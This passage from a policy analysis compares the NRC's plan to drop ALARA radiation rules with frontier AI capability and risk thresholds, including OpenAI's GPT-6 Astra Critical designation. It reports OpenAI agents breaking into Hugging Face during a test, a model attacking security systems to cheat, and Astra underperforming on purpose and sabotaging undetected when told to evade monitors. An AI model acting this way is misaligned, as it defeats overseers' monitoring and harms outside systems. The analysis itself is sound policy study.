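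Two months later, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory proposed keeping the yearly limit for workers at 50 mSv and raising the limit for the public fivefold, to 5 mSv. They argued that studies had generally found no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people received the dose slowly. The INWORKS result for total doses up to 100 mGy is an important exception, since its confidence interval excludes zero.

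The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026).

The NRC followed with its own proposal on 15 July 2026. The agency concluded that the linear model was still the best available basis for radiation protection, because no alternative had enough scientific support for use in regulation. It also declined to set a dose below which radiation counts as safe.

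The NRC already has specific limits for effects with a known threshold, such as skin damage, but it has no such threshold from which to set a limit for cancer.

The 2020 analysis also suggests that a determinate limit might not have given the nuclear industry what it wanted. If a threshold exists but is no higher than 1 rem, a limit set safely below it would be much stricter than the current worker limit of 5 rem a year.

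The basic limits would therefore stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for the public, but there would be more exceptions. Workers could exceed some annual limits if they stayed within a multi-year total, and licensees could apply for higher public limits case by case.

Keeping the linear model may also help the NRC in court. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a law-firm summary, notes that little new scientific evidence has appeared since the agency defended the model in 2021. Its change of position on ALARA looks more vulnerable. In 2021 the NRC said that ALARA was worth its cost and that its rules based on the linear model remained necessary for adequate protection. It now says the dose limits are enough.

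### How far below the limit?

A no-threshold model gives the risk at each dose but no point at which to stop reducing it. Exposure within a legal limit can still carry a substantial risk. At 5% per sievert, someone who received the public limit of 1 mSv every year for 70 years would have a 3.5 in 1,000 chance of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation, which is 35 times the upper benchmark in the EPA's benzene rule. A worker who received 50 mSv a year for 40 years would have a 10% chance.

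People usually receive much less than the limits allow. *Reason* puts the dose from living within a few miles of a nuclear plant at about 0.001 mSv a year, which gives a risk of 3.5 in a million over 70 years.

ALARA was the rule that required licensees to go below the limits. The NRC defined it as making "every reasonable effort" to keep doses as far below them as practical, given the purpose of the licensed work. With a linear model, a regulator can turn this into a calculation:

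value of avoiding one unit of dose = risk per unit × value of preventing a death

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the arbitrary figure used earlier for ethylene oxide, avoiding one sievert is worth 5% of that, or $500,000, and avoiding one rem is worth $5,000. If a $500 shield would cut a worker's dose from 1 rem to 0.5, the reduction is worth $2,500, so the plant should install it. A $10,000 shield with the same effect would not be reasonable.

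The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which licensees have to take more precautions as doses pass a series of trigger levels. The stated purpose is to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit. A plant would have to install the $500 shield only if its worker's dose passed a trigger level that required one. Yet under the linear model, which the NRC is keeping, the shield prevents the same amount of cancer regardless of where the trigger level is set.

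#### The arguments for and against

The NRC's main complaint is that companies and inspectors stopped asking whether a dose reduction was reasonable and came to expect every possible one. It reports that companies generally spend more to avoid a given dose than the agency's own published value would justify. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, calls ALARA "a fair idea" but says people disagree about what is reasonable, and that in practice it led to ever stricter measures.

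NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule telling motorists to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Nobody would know whether that meant 50 or 25. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because many states require drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions make that speed unsafe, and police and courts apply that rule even though it contains no number.

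Nieh is right that vague duties are a problem for engineers designing a new reactor, because they cannot know in advance when an inspector will be satisfied. But a binding figure for spending per rem avoided would remove much of the vagueness while keeping the duty. The NRC considered clarifying what ALARA was meant to require, but decided that this would not solve the problem for long.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that companies would lose an incentive to maintain practices that have protected workers and the public. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) notes that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The NRC answers that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and that companies can keep their existing programmes. For workers, the claim about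 health effects is hard to accept. Someone at the limit of 50 mSv a year would reach 100 mSv in two years, and INWORKS found more cancer deaths at higher doses even among people whose total was below 100 mSv.

Whether doses would actually rise is uncertain. Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors and more at new, smaller designs.

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save about $10.5 million a year, nearly all of it for industry, though it says it could not quantify every benefit. At $10 million per death, one additional cancer death a year would almost cancel those savings. Under the linear model, exposing 20,000 people to an extra 1 mSv each per year would cause one such death a year. The case for the rule therefore depends heavily on benefits outside the estimate, such as new reactors that companies would not otherwise build.

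Comments on the proposed rule closed on 31 August 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. In November the NRC published a final rule on licensing hearings under the same executive order, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a final radiation rule by the start of December. Even if it does, licence conditions, contracts or state laws may still require ALARA, and National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) advises companies to check them.

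## 2023 to 2026: Capability thresholds and risk thresholds for frontier AI

Since 2023, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have set levels that trigger extra precautions, much as the NRC proposes to do for radiation doses. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, at which a developer adds safeguards. A risk threshold would limit the probability and severity of harm, as the EPA's benchmarks of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 do for cancer. Developers rely almost entirely on capability thresholds, because they can test what a model does but have no accepted way to calculate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

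### From the first frameworks to Seoul

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. Another 11 companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in 2024.

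*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. The computing power used in training is a cruder proxy, but it is easy to measure. The European Union's AI Act uses it to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", starting at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues think such a figure can help decide which models to examine, but not which are safe enough to release.

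At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could base the thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or how people would use a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that 27 countries and the European Union announced at the same summit that they would define thresholds too.

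The condition about mitigation lets a company cross the "intolerable" threshold and carry on if it considers its safeguards adequate, so the limit is less fixed than the word suggests. The promise therefore depends on who judges the safeguards, and by what standard.

### What developers do at a threshold

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and now uses two capability levels. High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI will not release a model at either level until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs stronger safeguards during development. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

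The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its present protections, which include automatic filters for dangerous requests and measures against theft of the model. The policy recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not put a number on "significantly".

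Before February 2026, Anthropic was committed to bringing the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

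The argument has some merit, since the public's risk depends on every developer. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a commitment it will not follow. But the change removes a limit on the risk from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on what it expects to achieve, much as the EPA's 1976 vinyl chloride standard depended on what the available equipment could do.

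Comparing a model only with its competitors also allows total risk to grow. If each new model may add 10% to the risk that existing models already pose, ten releases can raise the total to 2.6 times its original level without any company breaking the rule. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company lists safeguards it "may include" when a model reaches a misuse level, and recommends how well to protect the model from theft. The company associates these levels with a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". For misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did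 not intend, Google DeepMind describes its levels as exploratory and gives no criteria for acceptable risk.

### GPT-6 Astra crosses the Critical threshold

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a capability threshold works in practice. A model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
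- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Further tests showed that it had. Outside the tests with known answers, experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combine them into an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI released the model two days later.

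Because of the designation, OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes safeguards that applied before release, including stricter isolation of research computers and monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

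Models above the Critical threshold are not all unsafe, or OpenAI would have had to keep Astra from the public. Models below it can also be unsafe. In July 2026, before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was using on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, whether a model's use was harmful depended on the safeguards around it, and the threshold mattered because it determined which safeguards OpenAI required.

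OpenAI has published some evidence that Astra's safeguards work. In a set of tests designed to trick models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and filters or account monitoring might stop an attacker who gets past the refusals. But a high refusal rate alone does not measure how likely a determined attacker is to fail.

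Another test gave the models very difficult tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. By the rule used earlier for tumour-free animals, seeing no attempts in 100 independent tests would rule out only attempt rates above about 3%.

The protections also had a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. OpenAI said it found these problems mainly when it gave the model such instructions, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

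OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its two September announcements, it did not give a probability of severe harm or explain what level of remaining risk would have been too high. The company has acknowledged that it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which it plans to revise.

### The argument for limiting risk directly

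Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability, because risk is what society cares about. Developers can also express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, a company may accept a far greater risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without realising it. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

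They object to relying on risk thresholds mainly because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst events may have causes nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and the weak points of national infrastructure.

A risk threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that different experts estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one expert might estimate the chance of obtaining a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it successfully. Dividing the estimate this way makes it harder for any one person to steer the result, though the company may still choose the experts.

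"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" recommends that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A developer would first decide how much risk to accept, then work out which capabilities could push the risk above that limit and what safeguards would keep it below.

Suppose a developer will not let a model add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. If 10 groups a year attempt one, and each has a 1 in a million chance of success without the model, the model may raise each group's chance to 2 in a million. The capability threshold then belongs at the point where a model would double a group's chance. If 100 groups make the attempt, the model may raise each group's chance by only 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how the right capability threshold can depend on the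 number of would-be attackers, which a test of the model cannot measure.

Koessler and colleagues observed that developers mostly considered whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, without estimating how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if few people are willing and able to misuse the model, or too loose if many are. They think that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. This seems sensible, but it leaves a company free to overrule an estimate it doesn't like, which risk thresholds were partly meant to prevent.

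### Twelve frameworks without a risk limit

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria to compare the frameworks of 12 developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. None of the 12 companies stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm with figures but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

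The study also found that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past them. It found that no company demonstrated in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. Without such a demonstration, an outsider cannot tell whether a threshold is too high or too low.

Low scores do not prove that companies manage risk badly, because Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks promised, and a company might do more or less than it promises. The scores also depend on judgment, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework that came third. The researchers assessed an older version of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. But it is easier to verify that a framework gives no probability than to verify a percentage score, and Anthropic's current thresholds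 still rely on words such as "significantly".

A company can also remove specific thresholds after its model exceeds them. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft framework from xAI, the developer of Grok, contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cybersecurity. The final framework, published the following month, no longer included them. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4's results, but outsiders could no longer hold the company to them.

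*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why better estimates are slow to arrive. It traces the standard method of estimating risk to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Engineers start with an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then estimate the probability of each failure and combine the probabilities. If an accident requires two independent safety systems to fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

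That method works best when engineers can list the possible failures. A general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody listed, and may hide its errors. Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches that might help. One breaks a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps and estimates each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. Assessors can update the network as test results and incidents accumulate. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what counts as the best available method.

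Raman and colleagues expect the uncertainty to produce a wide range of plausible risks, with no clear line between acceptable and intolerable ones. They recommend setting thresholds with "adequate margins of safety", much as toxicologists set limits below the doses at which they have seen harm. Such a margin would make a developer act before a model reached the dangerous level, but it works only if the developer knows roughly where that level is. Raman and colleagues do not draw explicit lines for intolerable outcomes.

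In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) see a wider mismatch between AI safety practices and established risk management. In the usual procedure, an organisation decides how to judge whether a risk is acceptable before it estimates risks. An AI developer that tests capabilities first and judges its safeguards afterwards has, in effect, left that decision until last.

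### Numbers that AI could borrow

Developers have put figures on how much harm counts as severe, while regulators in other industries have put figures on how likely a harm may be. The table combines figures reported by Stelling and colleagues with those collected by Koessler and colleagues:

| Who uses the figure | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | none given |
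| xAI | more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of attack | none given |
| US aviation regulator | a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear regulator | death of a member of the public | unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Regulators of various industries | an accident that kills 1,000 people | from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year |

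Koessler and colleagues also mention a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious person obtains a biological weapon, but as an example of a risk that a company might be accepting without saying so, not as a proposed limit.

The limits on the risk of accidents that kill 1,000 people differ between industries by a factor of 100,000, so an AI regulator that copied another industry's limit would still have to choose which industry. Most regulators seem to have copied earlier limits, which helps explain why a limit of 1 in a million a year is so common for the death of an individual. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had worked out a limit by systematically comparing costs and benefits.

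An AI regulator would also have to choose a unit for its risk limit, and the right choice is not obvious. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour, and the nuclear industry measures it per year of each reactor's operation. If each AI model were allowed a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, 50 models with independent risks would have a combined chance of about 1 in 20,000. American rocket regulators faced a similar problem with different dangers from the same launch. They once allowed 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced these limits with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

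### Laws that leave the level to developers

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, but legislators have so far mostly required companies to describe and follow their own rules.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Anthropic notes that the law defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, but these only determine which harms count and don't limit how likely a company may make them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The state can check a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 more easily than a promise to take "appropriate" measures, so the law may discourage companies from making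 precise commitments.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, the phrase federal law uses for industrial chemicals. The amended act dropped that prohibition and, like California's law, relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

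The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose models in proportion to how severe and probable those risks are. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Jackson and colleagues explain that signatories must model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, a term the code does not define.

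The European code also requires each signatory to decide whether the risks from its model are acceptable, and to include a safety margin in that decision. But the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so each company measures the margin from criteria it writes itself.

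## Does the carcinogen parallel hold for catastrophic AI harm?

Suppose a law required AI systems to be safe from causing a catastrophe, much as the Clean Air Act required emission standards to protect health with an ample margin of safety. If the risk rises with a model's capability and nobody knows of a harmless level, the regulator has much the same choices as the EPA had with vinyl chloride. It could define "safe" as zero risk, which would ban the technology, as whatever risk remains under best practice, or as a risk above zero that somebody has decided to accept. If a harmless level were known, the regulator could instead set the limit below it.

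California, New York and the European Union have so far mostly avoided the choice by relying on frameworks that developers write themselves. This approach comes closest to best practice. Whether the carcinogen problem applies in full to AI depends on how closely an AI system's capability resembles a dose.

### Bogen's comparison with chemicals and radiation

In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen (2026) compares AI with PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. DuPont's toxicologists linked PFAS to liver enlargement in rats around 1961, but the company suppressed the evidence. Bogen is mainly concerned with harms that build up slowly. For example, people may never notice that a hiring system consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower, though they can easily notice when one openly rejects a candidate.

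Bogen's main lesson from chemicals and radiation is that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions" and doesn't have to make an openly political claim. Her examples include the 2025 order that the NRC reconsider the linear no-threshold model. But an agency can also loosen protection without changing its default, as the NRC proposed to do by keeping the model and dropping ALARA.

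Bogen also wants to keep risk assessment separate from risk management, as the Red Book recommended. She writes that when a developer concludes that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much the choice of test determined that conclusion. This separation is harder for AI than it was at the EPA, because the same company builds the model, tests it, and decides how much risk to accept on everyone else's behalf.

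She acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited and the physics of radiation is stable, but new AI models keep appearing, and small changes to a model can make it much less safe. Restricting a system that produces text or images also raises questions of free expression that restricting an industrial solvent does not.

Bogen does not extend the comparison to sudden catastrophes, where it runs into further difficulties.

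### Capability is not a dose

A slope factor needs a unit of dose, but capability has no agreed unit. Training compute is only a crude proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues mention another candidate, the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, but caution that a risk estimate is meaningful only if its metric captures a relevant aspect of the risk. A slope per hour of task length would assign the same risk of helping with a biological attack to two models that can both finish an eight-hour programming task, even if one answers questions about viruses much better than the other.

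A model's capability is closer to a chemical's potency, and people's access to the model to exposure. A potent carcinogen sealed in a drum harms nobody, and a company can likewise restrict who uses a dangerous model. Unlike a chemical, however, an AI agent may try to escape its containment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Human attackers also adapt, so a safeguard that works this year may fail next year even if the model hasn't changed.

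#### Nothing to extrapolate from

Cancer risk assessors extrapolate down from doses at which harm has been observed, though the straight line they use may be the wrong shape. For catastrophic AI harm, the extrapolation goes up, from models that have not caused a catastrophe to more capable ones that might. By the 3/n rule, releasing 300 similar models without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 1% per model, and would provide little evidence about a more capable successor.

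Physicists faced a similar lack of data before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2004) reviews two attempts to put an upper bound on the risk using astrophysical evidence. For example, the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic ray strikes. There is no comparable natural evidence for AI.

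Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. For cyberattacks, these data could provide something like a point of departure, but assessors would have to extrapolate much further than they do for carcinogens. A $100 billion attack does 10 million times the damage of a $10,000 theft, whereas going from tumours in 10% of rats to a risk of 1 in a million covers a factor of 100,000.

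#### A curve that may jump

The best argument for assuming that cancer risk rises in a straight line at low doses is that a carcinogen often adds to a process that already causes cancer. Some AI risks also add to an existing process. Criminals already carry out cyberattacks, so a model that helps them slightly should make successful attacks slightly more common. Loss of control over an AI system does not add to an existing process, so the risk could stay near zero over a wide range of capability and then rise steeply.

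Even a familiar danger can seem to increase suddenly. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed. If a model gives the attacker a 50% chance at each step, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time, so less than doubling the chance at each step makes the attack about 19 times as likely to succeed.

#### A threshold that exists but has no known position

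Spam filters and chess programs cannot design a pathogen or escape human control. There is therefore a threshold below which AI systems cannot cause catastrophic harm, although nobody has identified it. Some carcinogens may have no such threshold.

This makes the "zero" option less drastic than it was for air pollution. A regulator could allow any system no more capable than models people have used widely for years without a catastrophe, and ban more capable ones until someone showed they were safe. Toxicologists similarly start from a dose with no observed effect.

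But such a level might not stay harmless. People connect old models to new tools, run more copies of them and discover better ways to use them. The rule would also stop work on the most advanced models, so developers would press for a higher limit. Nobody could then say how much safety margin remained, because the level at which the danger begins is unknown.

### When one event could kill everyone

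For a carcinogen, the risk to the most exposed person can be high while the expected number of cases is low, or the reverse. If a single event would kill everyone, the two measures always agree, because each person's risk is the probability of the event and the expected number of deaths is that probability multiplied by the world's population.

A lifetime risk of 1 in a million, the lower benchmark in the EPA's benzene rule, is about 1.4 in 100 million a year. Across 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths over a lifetime, or about 114 a year. A carcinogen that posed this risk to everyone would almost certainly kill close to 8,000 people. A 1 in a million chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone has the same expected toll, but probably nobody would die.

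The two cases have the same number of expected deaths, but that number leaves out other losses. After 8,000 people die of cancer, doctors can study their cases, courts can compensate families and regulators can tighten the limit. After extinction, nobody is left to do any of this, and no later generations are born. Even a disaster with survivors could destroy the farms, hospitals and governments they need.

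#### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Regulators of dams and nuclear plants often use a chart that shows how frequently accidents may happen, depending on how many people they kill. The permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises, and how steeply it should fall is a value judgment. If it falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, the product of the two stays constant, so the chart gives no extra weight to losing many people at once. A hundredfold fall would give large accidents extra weight.

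Koessler and colleagues cite British limits on transporting dangerous substances. Under these limits, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people, while 1 in a million is acceptable.

If the limit tightens tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, extending the British "acceptable" figure to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of 1 in 8 trillion a year. If it tightens a hundredfold instead, the limit is 8 million times stricter still. Nobody designed these charts for extinction, so the results are only a rough guide.

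Kent reached an even stricter limit than 1 in 8 trillion by comparing the collider with the rules on radiation. To be consistent with them, he argued, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) a year, even if future generations count for nothing. The table gives the expected deaths under each limit:

| Basis for the limit | Highest yearly probability that everyone dies | Expected deaths a year |
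|---|---|---|
| Lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 | 11,400 |
| Lifetime risk of 1 in a million | 1 in 70 million | 114 |
| At most one expected death a year | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| British transport limit, extended at the tenfold rate | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |
| Kent's comparison with radiation policy | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000008 |

The EPA's benchmarks are therefore far too loose for extinction by the standards that other regulators apply to large accidents.

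The collider physicists worked without an agreed limit on acceptable risk. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), one team at first described its upper bound on the risk as "comfortable". In a revised paper, the team put the upper bound for one model at 1 in 100,000, removed the word "comfortable" and declined to define an acceptable risk. Kent calculated that the team's most conservative bound allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

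A much higher limit might be reasonable for AI if its benefits were large enough. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that agencies sometimes accept considerably higher risks for that reason. People also accept large risks for themselves. NASA allows a 1 in 270 chance that a mission will kill its crew, according to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. But astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have had no say.

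### Counting only what one developer adds

Developers often estimate only the marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to some baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains the reasoning for models that anyone can download. If a model only repeats what other tools already do cheaply, releasing it adds little danger. Marginal risk is also easier to measure, because testers can compare people who have the model with people who do not.

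Cancer regulators also count added risk, but they measure it against the risk without the plant's emissions, so a company cannot justify emitting more benzene by pointing out that its neighbour has worse filters.

Some AI companies reserve the right to do something similar. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of 13 published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

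The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's refusals prevent little harm but still hinder legitimate users. Williams and colleagues object that this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. A company may also misjudge its rival, since it cannot see all the rival's safeguards.

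The argument is weaker for accidents. The harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whichever company's model gives it. But each new model adds another chance of disaster from loss of control.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the moral problem with the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can correctly say that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

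Judged by the risk it adds, a new AI developer also looks safer the more dangerous the industry already is. If four developers each had an independent 50% chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 94%. A fifth developer with the same odds would raise it to about 97%, adding only 3 percentage points.

The choice of baseline determines whether small increases in risk add up unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Estimates made against the first baseline include the danger that earlier models added, while estimates made against the second count only what the new model adds. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as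 the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. They are especially concerned about downloadable models, which a developer cannot effectively withdraw.

A moving baseline does not have to lower standards. European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a developer cannot justify greater danger by pointing to a competitor's poor record.

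Marginal risk can help a company decide whether an extra precaution would do any good, but the public also needs to know the total risk. Anthropic's current policy partly meets this need. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company is meant to be candid about absolute risk in its regular risk reports, even when a model adds little to it. A regulator could go further by capping the total risk and dividing it among developers. If the cap were 1 in a million a year, each of ten developers would be allowed about 1 in 10 million.

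### Whether to set a number now

The strongest case for a numeric limit is that developers already accept some chance of catastrophe when they build and release their most capable models. Stating the figure would let others challenge it. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks companies that consider the risk acceptably low to quantify that belief in public. MIRI expects disaster if anyone builds superintelligent AI soon. MIRI's reliability engineer knew of no major developer that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

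Even a very rough estimate can sometimes show whether a risk exceeds a limit. In a 2023 survey cited in the engineer's essay, AI experts gave a median probability of 5% or 10% that AI would cause human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Even if 5% were a thousand times too high, the true probability would be 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times a limit of 1 in a million. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million.

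But the survey collected opinions, and nobody has measured the risk. The engineer also cautions that the figure covers the whole field, not one project in one year, and leaves out AI's benefits. A survey could not disprove a company's estimate that its own risk is 1 in 10 million.

The company also could not prove its figure from experience. Under the 3/n rule, showing that the risk is below 1.4 in 100 million a year would take about 210 million years of operation without a catastrophe. A regulator that required such proof would in effect ban the model. If it accepted a calculation instead, it would be relying on the calculation's assumptions.

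Those assumptions are the main reason to fear false precision. Suppose an assessor divides a scenario into five steps and estimates each probability to within a factor of three. If all the errors ran in the same direction, the true probability behind an estimate of 1 in a million could be as high as 1 in 4,000 or as low as 1 in 240 million, and this ignores scenarios nobody thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide such uncertainty. Calculation can also become an excuse for delay. Bogen cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who feared that ever more refined risk estimates would postpone action on harms already obvious to the people suffering them.

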